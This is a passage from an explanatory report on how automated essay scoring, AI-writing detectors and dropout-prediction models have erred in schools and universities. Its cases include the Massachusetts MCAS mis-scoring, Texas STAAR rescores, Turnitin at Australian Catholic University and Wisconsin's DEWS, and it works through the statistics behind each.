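Twenty essays are one point apart, so the top of the fraction is 20. Random marking with the same totals would put 50 essays one point apart and 12.5 essays two points apart, so the bottom is 50 + 4 × 12.5 = 100. The QWK is 1 − 20/100 = 0.80. A machine that gave every essay a 1 would agree with the human half the time, but its QWK would be 0.

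Suppose the example is scaled up to 10,000 essays, and the machine scores 19 essays as 0 when they deserve a 2. The top of the fraction rises from 2,000 to 2,076, the bottom stays at 10,000, and the QWK falls from 0.80 to 0.79. Such a small drop is unlikely to stop a testing programme, even though 19 students have received the lowest score for some of the best work.

Errors like these are most likely on unusual essays. If only a handful of students wrote their answer as a dialogue, the engine had few examples to learn from.

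### Human markers

Human markers also disagree with each other, which is one of the better arguments for automation. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites research on British psychology degrees that found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers on compulsory units. It also cites a study that found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72 for university exam answers.

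The other arguments for automated marking are that it saves money and time. Texas redesigned its STAAR tests to include more written answers. The state says marking them all by hand would take four to five times as many scorers, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results (KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026)).

Disagreement between human markers also limits what an agreement statistic can show. A human score is a proxy for an essay's quality, so an engine that matches human markers has learned their habits as well as their judgement.

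### Massachusetts in 2025

In Massachusetts, an automated scoring engine gives the first score to essays in the state test, MCAS, for grades 3 to 8. People read 10% of them as a check, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. In grade 10, every essay gets one score from the engine and one from a person.

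In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some preliminary scores didn't fit the essays. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, then looked at three of the essays. She thought one score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it six.

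The state's testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and arranged for rescoring. The state eventually put the number of wrongly scored essays at about 1,400 out of 750,000, or 0.19%, across 145 districts. That is nearly ten essays per district, though the state described the average as one or two students per district.

The state blamed a "temporary technical issue" and said it was resolved in early August. The public record does not show whether the model or the software around it failed. The model may have misjudged the essays, or another part of the system may have cut off the text or attached a score to the wrong student. The remedy depends on which failed, since more training essays would not fix a fault in the software. Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people read 10% of the essays might be too little for such high-stakes tests.

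If the faulty essays were all in grades 3 to 8 and the human check was a random sample, people would have read about 140 of them. Among about 75,000 checked essays, 140 bad scores would barely change the average agreement. The department says it learned of the problem during the period when districts could report discrepancies, so the human check evidently hadn't revealed it before the preliminary scores went out.

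### The rise in zeros in Texas

When Texas began automated scoring in December 2023, many more students than before got zero for their written answers. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, reported the largest increase. It found that about eight in ten written responses on the English II exam got zero that autumn, compared with about a quarter in the spring, when people scored them all.

The Texas Tribune (2024) reported two explanations from the state. Before the redesign, a student could get zero only by leaving the answer blank, whereas the new marking scheme also gives zero to responses that lack coherent structure or evidence. This is a concept shift, because the same answer can now deserve a different score. The state also said that many students who take the test in December are retaking it after failing it earlier.

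The first explanation has good support. Texas Public Radio (2024) reported that 54% of fourth graders in Houston got zero on the written part in 2023, compared with about 5% in 2021. Those figures seem to come from the spring test, so the increase came before the engine was introduced. The second explanation is weaker in at least one district. In Lewisville, some high school students take the test for the first time in December, and the district also saw a "drastic increase" in zeros. Its officials couldn't tell whether the engine or the question was responsible.

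Zeros remained common in spring 2024, when 39% of third graders and 48% of fifth graders in Texas got no points for written responses, according to the Dallas Observer's *Half of Dallas ISD Students Scored Zero on Writing STAAR*. Dallas superintendent Stephanie Elizalde said the district's auditors had given fives and sixes to some of the samples scored as zero.

So the new marking scheme probably caused most of the increase, but the engine may have added to it. One way to find out would be for people to mark a random sample of the engine's zeros without knowing the original score. After the December test, the state let district staff book appointments to view responses that had received zero, but they could not use these appointments to raise scoring questions or ask for a rescore (Texas Education Agency).

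### What the Texas rescores can show

Districts can separately ask for a person to rescore a test. They pay $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes. Requests have risen sharply:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests across Texas (reading tests) | 2,758 | 21,620 | 64,489 |
| Tests submitted by Dallas | over 4,600 | 5,420 | over 5,100 |
| Share of Dallas submissions raised | about 43% | 35% | 34% |

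The state and Dallas counts for 2024 are inconsistent, perhaps because they cover different tests or dates. The Dallas figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), and the rest come from KSAT.

A third of the rescored tests received higher scores, but this isn't the engine's overall error rate, because districts chose tests they thought had been scored too low. The state also doesn't allow a rescore to lower a score. If two equally good markers often differ by a point, a second reading will raise some scores even when the first marker did nothing wrong. The results also depend on how a district selects its tests. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) reports that scores went up on three of the four tests Somerset submitted, while 144 of 597 changed in Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City.

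The state emphasizes that rescoring changed the scores of less than 0.5% of all open-ended responses on the 2026 reading exams. This figure isn't an error rate either, because nobody rescored most of the other responses.

The engine had given 58% of the more than 13,300 reading scores that went up on rescoring in 2026, and people had given 42%. People give only about a quarter of first scores in Texas, so a human score was roughly twice as likely as a machine score to go up. The engine passes borderline and unusual answers to people, so this difference doesn't show that people are worse markers. But it does make the rescores weak evidence against automation in particular.

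The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain. Dallas submitted about 450 of these tests, and 85% came back with higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases the score rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Across Texas, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted went up. Ordinary disagreement between markers would seldom produce changes that large, even in tests selected because their scores looked wrong. Elizalde asked what had happened in third grade, and the state's general replies about variability in marking don't answer her question.

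Several districts had sued the state over its ratings, partly because of automated scoring, and lost in July 2025. The court said that a rescore shows whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. It also relied on evidence given for the state by Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on testing. He attributed the low scores to a real decline in achievement.

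In September 2026, Texas gave extra credit to about 27,200 students for answers of a word or a short phrase, which the engine had not scored (Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026)). The correction is therefore not further evidence against the engine.

### Length, rare words and nonsense

Students who write well under time pressure also tend to write more, so length predicts the score even though markers aren't supposed to reward it. A marking engine that relies on length has learned a shortcut, which students can exploit by padding their essays. Corsi and colleagues cite research predating large language models in which engines matched human marks while rewarding length and sophisticated vocabulary.

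Les Perelman, a former director of undergraduate writing at MIT, gave the best-known demonstration. In 2014, he and a group of students built the BABEL generator, a program that took up to three keywords and produced grammatical but meaningless paragraphs full of rare words. Commercial scoring engines gave some of these essays high marks. Perelman later reported that e-rater also gave high scores to BABEL essays submitted through a GRE practice service.

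In response, ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) accepted that BABEL essays might get undeserved high scores and trained a classifier to flag them. On the real GRE, a person also reads each essay, so a nonsense essay would have had to fool that reader too. Both defences are reasonable, but flagging one generator's output doesn't enable the engine to evaluate an argument. Perelman's essays were deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often the engine mis-scores students who are trying to write well.

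Texas's scoring engine also flags answers that are repetitive, copy the reading passage, seem off-topic or use vocabulary unlike that in the training answers, and sends them to human markers.

Human markers can also be swayed by length. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between human scores and essay length in one large collection of essays, while the language model's scores depended less on length. An engine trained on those human scores could learn the same preference without any fault in its design.

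### Differences between groups

If scoring engines and human markers give weight to different features, they may score groups with different writing habits differently. Three ETS researchers, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, compared e-rater's scores with human scores on the GRE and TOEFL by gender, ethnicity and country in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (2012). The scores were very similar for most groups, but e-rater tended to score test-takers from mainland China higher than human markers did, and African Americans lower.

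This doesn't establish which scores were right. A human marker may notice that a fluent passage is memorised and off the point, while an engine that counts features may give it a high score. That could explain some of the Chinese result, but human markers have biases too. On the GRE, ETS limited the effect on students by using e-rater to check the human score and bringing in another human marker when the two scores differed widely.

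An average over everyone would have hidden these differences, as it hid the missed collapsed lungs in the X-ray study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. Newer engines have this problem too. Corsi and colleagues cite work in which machine scores varied with a writer's gender, race or first language, traits that models can infer from the text. Detectors of AI-written text have a related problem with non-native writers.

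### Large language models as markers

Officials in Texas and New Jersey say their marking engines are not generative AI of the kind behind ChatGPT. Studies of large language models therefore don't apply to the state programmes, but they are relevant to universities, where some staff have begun trying these models for marking.

Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Agreement between language models and human markers, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. The researchers didn't calculate an average because the studies differed too much in their models, tasks and reporting methods.

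Corsi and colleagues tested how far a good result at one university carries over to another. They collected 761 psychology assignments that three British universities had already marked, and asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to mark them without seeing any marked examples. They tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, chose the most accurate version for each model and tested it on the rest.

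The best QWK was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. GPT-5.4 was the strongest single model at Cambridge but the weakest at Manchester Metropolitan on the same measure. A university that adopted it because of the Cambridge result could therefore have got much less accurate marking than it expected. Claude and Gemini marked most accurately when their instructions left out the university's marking criteria, so it is doubtful that they were marking as a member of staff would.

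All three models pulled marks towards the middle, marking weak essays too high and strong essays too low. GPT did this despite explicit instructions to resist it. Averaging the three models' marks didn't reliably help, because they all made the same error. The models' stated confidence carried no useful information, so a university couldn't use it to decide which essays a person should mark.

The comparison with human markers is imperfect because each assignment had only one agreed mark, and the researchers had to take their figures for disagreement between markers from other studies. By those figures, the best model's ranking of the Cambridge essays was within the human range. The results also provide little evidence about how a model trained on a university's own marked essays would perform.

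Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* describes a report in which AI and human marks matched fairly well overall but differed considerably on individual criteria. A student who used the AI's marks on those criteria as feedback could work on the wrong weakness.

### Which essays a person reads

Around 2016, New Jersey began giving each piece of student writing one human and one automated score. A second person read it if the two scores were far apart. By 2025, the automated system alone scored about 90% of essays. For a new test the state introduced in 2026, its contractor, Cambium, expected to send 25% of responses to people, including those the system identifies as "unusual" or "borderline" (Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*).

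Texas also sends at least 25% of answers to people, including any the engine scores with low confidence. Low-confidence answers are often on the border between two scores, where an error usually lowers a student's score by one point. A confident error is more dangerous. If the engine gives a good but unusual essay a zero with high confidence, only a filter or a random check might send it to a person.

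Both states have another safeguard for students who narrowly miss a result. In 2026, Texas automatically rescored long written answers when a student was one point short of the next performance level. New Jersey has a person review the writing if the student is within two points of the passing score and got the lowest possible score on both parts of the marking scheme, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

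These rules direct human review to essays where a small correction can change a student's result, but they can miss the largest errors. If an essay wrongly gets zero, a student who should have passed comfortably may end up well below the passing score, outside the range for review. Steve Beatty, the president of New Jersey's largest teachers' union, wants a person to reassess the writing of every student who fails. That would catch this error, but not a wrong zero that lowers an excellent result to an ordinary one. The Massachusetts rule for grade 10, which requires a human score for every essay, covers both cases but gives up much of the saving that led states to buy the engines.

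## Detectors of AI-written student work

In early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, universities began using software to estimate whether AI wrote a student's essay. A false positive can harm a student much more than a wrong mark, and it is harder to contest. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a plagiarism checker can show the source of a copied passage, but a detector gives only a prediction and a score, which nobody can check against evidence.

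### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the words the writer actually chose. For a text of N words:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose a model gives four successive words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. This is equivalent to choosing between about 2.8 equally likely words at each step. If the writer replaces one of the 1/4 words with a rare word of probability 1/400, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 8.9.

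The simplest detectors flag a text when its perplexity is below a threshold. Some also use burstiness, or how much the predictability varies across the text. Chatbots write by choosing probable words, so low perplexity is a reasonable sign of AI writing, but people write predictable text too. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) mentions that several detectors flagged the Constitution of the United States.

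A more common case is a student who writes in a second language, using a limited vocabulary and standard sentence patterns from a textbook. For this student, predictable wording is a spurious cue of AI authorship. The cue has a better basis than the hospital markers on chest X-rays, because the way chatbots work makes their wording predictable, but it doesn't establish who wrote an essay.

### Classifiers and OpenAI's withdrawn detector

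Other detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine text. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already had, added a detector of this kind in April 2023. According to Turnitin's *AI writing FAQs UK* (2023), the software cuts an essay into overlapping segments of a few hundred words and gives each sentence a score between 0 (human) and 1 (AI). A classifier needn't use perplexity, but it can still learn to treat predictable wording as a sign of AI if such wording separates the two classes in its training data.

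OpenAI released its own classifier in January 2023 and described it in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). The company trained it on pairs of human and AI texts on the same topic, which should keep it from using the topic as a cue. On a set of difficult English texts, it caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, it would flag 26 of them and 81 of the other 900, so about three in four flags would be wrong.

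OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy. The company had published the error rates at launch and warned people not to rely on the tool for decisions, so this wasn't an unexpected failure in the sense used here. It had also warned that such classifiers can be wrong with extremely high confidence on text unlike their training data. OpenAI later held back another detector, partly because it might harm people who write English as a second language, according to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*.

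### The TOEFL essays

Early evidence of that harm came from Stanford. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, *Patterns*, 2023) tested seven detectors in March 2023, including GPTZero, Originality.ai and an older OpenAI detector for text from GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The researchers ran them on 91 essays for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, from a Chinese educational forum, and on 88 essays by American eighth graders. All the essays were older than ChatGPT, so the researchers counted every flag as an error.

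On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

The two groups of essays differed in many ways besides the writers' first language, including the task and the writers' ages. Liang and colleagues therefore also asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's and to simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, then ran the detectors again.

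| | Flagged as written | Flagged after the change |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL essays, vocabulary enriched | 61.2% | 11.8% |
| American essays, vocabulary simplified | 5.2% | 56.7% |

In the first row, the detectors flagged far fewer essays after ChatGPT had enriched them, which is remarkable because the essays were now partly machine-written. The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChatGPT had rewritten those essays too, so flagging them was arguably correct.

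The researchers also found that low perplexity wasn't limited to beginners' writing. They examined 1,574 papers accepted by a machine learning conference whose submission deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity than the others, even after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' ratings.

Liang and colleagues called their study a pilot and acknowledged that the samples were small and that most of the detectors were built on GPT-2. Turnitin, whose detector they didn't test, objected that all the TOEFL essays were under 150 words, too short for its software to accept.

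### Later tests of the gap

Turnitin then ran its own test, with up to 2,000 texts for each combination of native or non-native writer and long or short text. For texts of at least 300 words, it found only a small, statistically insignificant difference in false positives between native and non-native writers. For texts of 150 to 300 words, the gap was larger and the error rate was significantly above the company's 1% target. Turnitin had no comparable collection of full-length university essays, so most of the non-native samples were short school-level tasks. Turnitin was also testing its own product, but the results support the idea that text length matters.

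More independent evidence comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), a study of 7,462 applications to an American master's programme from 2020 to 2025. Each application included several essays of 250 to 500 words. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect. The researchers found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken English tests.

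GPTZero was one of the seven detectors in the Stanford study, but the product had changed since 2023. Isley and colleagues also counted only its high-confidence results that AI had written most of an essay, a stricter rule that reduces false positives. Applicants to a competitive graduate programme may also write better English than people practising for TOEFL. So the two results don't contradict each other, but the 61% can't be assumed to apply to current commercial detectors. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports work in which carefully developed detectors were not necessarily biased against non-native writers.

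In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. It had flagged so few essays written before ChatGPT that most of this difference is probably because more international applicants used AI. A university therefore can't conclude that a detector is biased just because it flags more international students.

Many freely available research detectors still perform very badly. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers, each in its original form and as revised by a professional editor. On originals from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. Four simple measures of predictability flagged almost all of these originals, while Binoculars, which compares the probabilities that different language models give the same text,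 flagged almost none. A detector can therefore use predictability without wrongly flagging these writers' work.

Editing made some detectors flag more documents and others fewer, although the authors and content stayed the same. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it doesn't measure a gap between groups. One of its authors works for the company that edited the documents and supplied the data.

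### Error rates by tool

Two recent benchmarks compare commercial detectors on the same texts. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a working paper by Jabarian and Imas (2025) of the University of Chicago, used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including novels, news and product reviews. The researchers had four language models write a matching passage for each. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 pre-2022 human passages of about 500 words each and on text from newer language models.

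The table's 2025 figures use a threshold of 0.5 on each detector's scale, and the ranges cover the four language models. The 2026 figures use each detector's default verdict.

| Detector | Human text flagged, 2025 | AI text missed, 2025 | Human text flagged, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0 of 495 |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0 of 495 |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 19 of 495 (3.8%) |
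| RoBERTa (open source) | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | not tested |

The best commercial detectors are much better than those of 2023, but GPTZero and Originality.ai swapped ranks between the 2025 and 2026 tests. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 errors in 2026 were on fiction, so a buyer who looked only at its results on news or science would have seen few errors. In the 2025 test, shorter texts were harder to classify. With thresholds chosen to suit each genre, GPTZero flagged 2.4% of human-written Amazon reviews as AI-written and none of the human-written résumés.

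Neither benchmark contained student essays. Epoch AI used well-known writers, who are unlikely to have the restricted vocabulary that caused errors in 2023. With no errors in 1,992 passages, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.15%, and with none in 495, as high as about 0.6%.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution should decide how many false positives it can accept, then compare how much AI text each detector misses at that rate. With false positives capped at 0.5%, Pangram was the only detector that still missed very little AI text. They recommend a strict cap for education, partly so that a student who only had help with grammar is unlikely to be flagged.

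### Two moving distributions

A detector has to distinguish human writing from machine writing, and both keep changing. Machine writing changes whenever a company releases a new model. According to University of Southern California guidance for instructors, Turnitin had trained its detector only on text from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and their variants when it launched the tool. Developers can retrain their detectors, but they are always responding to models that students already have.

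The RoBERTa detector in the table shows what can happen when a detector isn't updated. Its developers trained it on GPT-2 text from 2019. On text from the 2025 models, its AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.78, and for many kinds of text it was close to guessing. The newer models can't fully explain its failure, because it also flagged nearly all of the older human writing.

Users can also deliberately change machine text. Epoch AI found that all three commercial detectors missed a larger share of AI text when the language model imitated a particular author's style, especially in scientific writing. A student who tries to avoid detection may therefore be harder to catch than one who pastes in a chatbot's first answer, and an honest student has no reason to take precautions.

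Student writing is changing because students now use grammar checkers, translators and chatbots. Turnitin reported that 53.6% of the Australian submissions it processed between October 2025 and April 2026 used some AI, according to InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (2026). That figure comes from a detector, so it includes the detector's errors.

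The false-positive rates above come from writing older than ChatGPT, because researchers can't be sure that a person wrote more recent texts. Students in 2026 may write differently, even without using AI, because they have read so much chatbot prose. To measure the current rate, a university would need essays that students wrote under supervision.

A detector estimates whether AI produced the words, but a university uses that estimate as a proxy for whether the student broke its rules. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* points out that a high score may come from AI use that the student disclosed. If a university starts to permit translation software, the correct verdict on an essay that used it changes, even though the text is the same. This is called concept shift, and improving the detector would not fix it.

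### Turnitin's error rate and its advice

Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, puts the false-positive rate for whole documents below 1% when the software marks at least 20% of the text as AI-written. She puts the rate for single sentences at around 4%. The company checked the document rate on 800,000 academic texts written before ChatGPT. Turnitin declined to let Bloomberg test the product, and neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI included it in their comparisons.

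False positives are more common when Turnitin's AI score is below 20%. Turnitin first put an asterisk beside such scores, and in July 2024 it stopped showing a number for them, according to Mount Royal University in Canada. Higher scores are also approximate. The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a score of 50% could mean anything from 35% to 65%.

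The score is also easy to misread. A score of 84% means that the software attributes 84% of the text to AI, not that there is an 84% chance the student cheated.

Turnitin has fairly consistently advised that the score should not be the only basis for action against a student, because the model may misidentify human writing. Chechitelli told THE Journal (*Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks*, 2023) that teachers should use the score to start a conversation, and that behind each false positive is "a real student".

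### Honest students in a large university

Suppose a university receives 30,000 submissions in a year, all written without AI. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag 300 of them, compared with 30 at a rate of 0.1%. If students had used AI for a tenth of the submissions, the false flags would fall only to 270 and 27, because the false-positive rate applies only to human-written work.

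Students submit more than one piece of work, so each student's risk is higher than the rate per submission. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n submissions with a false-positive rate of f is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

For example, the 30,000 submissions might come from 3,750 students who each hand in eight a year, or 24 over a three-year degree.

| | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% |
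|---|---|---|
| False flags in a year | 300 | 30 |
| Chance that an honest student gets one in a year | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| Chance over three years | 21.4% | 2.4% |
| Students with at least one over three years | 804 | 89 |

At Turnitin's stated limit of 1%, more than one honest student in five would get a false flag before graduating.

The errors probably aren't independent, because a student's style stays much the same from one essay to the next. That would concentrate the false flags on fewer people. If a student's style gives each essay a 20% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one over eight essays is 83%, and the chance of two or more is about 50%. A disciplinary panel could easily treat the second flag as confirmation of the first, although the student's style caused both.

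A false flag becomes a false accusation only if somebody acts on it. How often that happens depends on the university.

### Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University (ACU) used Turnitin's detector from April 2023 to March 2025. ACU (2023) told its staff that no university had access to the tool before Turnitin released it on 5 April 2023, so ACU could not have tested it on its own students' work in advance.

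The university knew about the risk of false positives. ACU's *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks* told staff to treat the score as an initial flag and never as the only evidence. It advised "extreme caution" with scores below 20%. In 2024, ACU added that its academic integrity team would dismiss any case that rested on the indicator alone.

The Australian broadcaster ABC obtained emails and documents indicating that, in practice, ACU regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone (Bergin, 2025, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*). Bergin reports that the software marked one paramedic student's essay as 84% AI-written. When he asked for further evidence, the university sent him a copy of the essay without the highlighting.

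ACU officers also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, which in effect made them prove their innocence. The university says it no longer does this. ACU took six months to clear one nursing student. Her transcript showed "results withheld" during that time, and she believes this is partly why she missed out on a graduate job.

According to internal documents, there were nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, the deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and had immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. She wouldn't say how many students it had wrongly accused.

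About 1,500 of the 6,000 cases, or a quarter, were dismissed, but that isn't a count of false positives. Some of the cases had nothing to do with AI. A university may also dismiss a case against a guilty student for lack of evidence, or uphold one against an innocent student.

The figures are hard to reconcile in any case. Broadley said that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI. If only about 600 referrals concerned anything else, there could not have been many more than 1,200 confirmed breaches. Those breaches and the 1,500 dismissals account for less than half of the 6,000 referrals. Some of the rest may have ended in a lesser finding, such as "poor academic practice", or the documents may have overcounted, as Broadley said.

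Asking for evidence beyond a detector's score is good policy, but that evidence has to be independent of the score. ACU's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* lists made-up references, which are strong evidence of a problem. It also lists repetitive or slightly off-topic material, which a weak writer may produce without AI, and an absence of typing errors, which may only mean that the student was careful.

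Staff may not be good at spotting AI use from the writing, either. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge whether essays were AI-written, and scored their answers against GPTZero's classifications. The officers' AUROC was 0.70, which is better than guessing but far too low to settle a disputed case.

In March 2025, ACU (2025) announced that it would pilot turning the indicator off from 17 March, after consultation and because of "several key concerns". Bergin reports that the university abandoned the tool because it found the tool ineffective, and that internal documents show the university had known of problems for more than a year. Broadley said the university regretted the effect of slow investigations on some students. ACU has never published an error rate for its own students, so it isn't clear how often the detector was wrong there. Using the detector's score as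 proof was a separate failure, and a more accurate detector would have reduced the resulting mistakes but not prevented them.

Lecturers at ACU can still refer suspected cases with other evidence, and students were still complaining online about such accusations in September 2025. Cape Argus (2025) reports that the University of Cape Town also stopped using Turnitin's AI score from October 2025, citing doubts about its reliability. The University of Melbourne still uses the detector as one source of information among several. Its guidance page, *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*, tells staff that a high score isn't proof and that a formulaic style, or a subject that requires one, may make a false positive more likely.

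Students in England and Wales can take complaints to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), published by the British higher education think tank HEPI, describes four cases of alleged AI use that the ombudsman summarised in July 2025. The ombudsman upheld or partly upheld three. In one, it found that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for people who write English as a second language.

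## Dropout prediction in Wisconsin and Nevada

American schools use models to predict whether a child of 12 or 13 will finish high school. The outcome isn't known for years, and by then the school may have acted on the prediction, as intended. Wisconsin's predictions were fairly accurate, but researchers couldn't establish that the predictions helped more students graduate. Nevada took a score designed for the same purpose and used it to distribute money.

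### What an early-warning system is for

An early-warning system compares a student's records with those of earlier students who graduated or failed to. Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS, in 2012. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) describes DEWS as a substitute for $20 million in grants to struggling districts, a more direct measure that the department had requested but the governor cut from the budget.

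The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists the model's main inputs, all from the previous school year: attendance, suspensions and expulsions, changes of school, and state test results. The model also used the student's school and demographic traits, including race. It gave each student in grades 6 to 9 a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 was supposed to mean that 60% of similar students had graduated within four years of starting high school.

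Schools also saw a risk label for each student. The label was "high risk" if the score plus a margin of error, usually about three points, was below 78.5, "low risk" if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and "moderate" otherwise.

In a 2015 fact sheet, *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction compared a flag to a car's "check engine" light. Staff were supposed to look at the student's current grades, attendance and behaviour, then decide whether to offer support such as tutoring or counselling.

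### How well the scores ranked students

The main independent evaluation, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), used nearly a decade of the department's data. It compared the system's scores for about 215,000 eighth graders with what happened to those students in high school. The AUROC was 0.80, somewhat below the 0.86 estimated in earlier work on the system.

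Nearly 97% of students with a low-risk label graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate and fewer than 70% of those labelled high. About 11% of students get the high-risk label each year and 6% the moderate one. For 1,000 students, those rates give roughly these numbers:

| Label | Students | Graduate on time | Don't graduate on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 77 | 33 |
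| Moderate risk | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 805 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 932 | 68 |

The table is approximate, since about 100 in 1,000 Wisconsin students fail to graduate on time and some students had too little data to get a score. The high and moderate labels together cover 43 of the 68 non-graduates, or 63%, which is consistent with the department's 2015 claim that DEWS would identify over six in ten.

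The scores were badly calibrated and consistently understated students' chances of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues call this benign for ranking, since students with higher scores did graduate more often. But the error differed between groups. Among students whose real graduation rate was 80%, White students scored about 35 and non-White students closer to 60. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would therefore reach the White students first, although both groups were at equal risk. The researchers found similar patterns for students with disabilities and for those who qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches.

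### The dispute over false alarms

The Markup reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a student wouldn't graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues found a similar result, since most of the students in the top row of the table did graduate.

The high-risk label meant that a student's estimated chance of graduating was below about 78%, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have put the label on many future graduates. A flag that is right three times in ten can still be a good reason for a counsellor to look at a student's records, but teachers who see only a red label may wrongly conclude that the student will probably fail to graduate. Educators told The Markup that they had received little training on how the predictions worked, and students called the labels stigmatising.

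The investigation also found a higher false alarm rate for Black and Hispanic students than for White students. The difference was 42 percentage points for Black students and 18 points for Hispanic students, according to Privacy International's summary, *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts*.

A gap like this can appear even if a flag indicates the same risk in every group. Suppose that in each of two groups, 30% of flagged students and 3% of unflagged students fail to graduate on time. The system flags 500 of 1,000 students in the first group and 100 of 1,000 in the second, because the first group is at greater risk. In the first group, 350 of the 835 on-time graduates were false alarms, or 42%. In the second, 70 of the 943 were, or 7%.

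The reported rate fits the calibration results if it is a share of graduates, as in this example. It is hard to reconcile with them if it is a share of flagged students, because non-White students graduated less often than White students with the same score. If the rate is a share of graduates, DEWS could harm non-White students in two ways. More of those who would graduate anyway got a discouraging label, and those who needed help came later in the list than equally at-risk White students.

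The department declined to answer The Markup's questions about DEWS in detail. Its spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, said that the data analysis wasn't racist and was "math that reflects our systems". She argued that the department needed such tools because the education system itself was systemically racist. When The Markup sent its findings, she replied that its reporters had a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the system but didn't explain what they had misunderstood. In a statement quoted by PBS Wisconsin, the department said that DEWS used the past to predict the future in order to "change course in the present".

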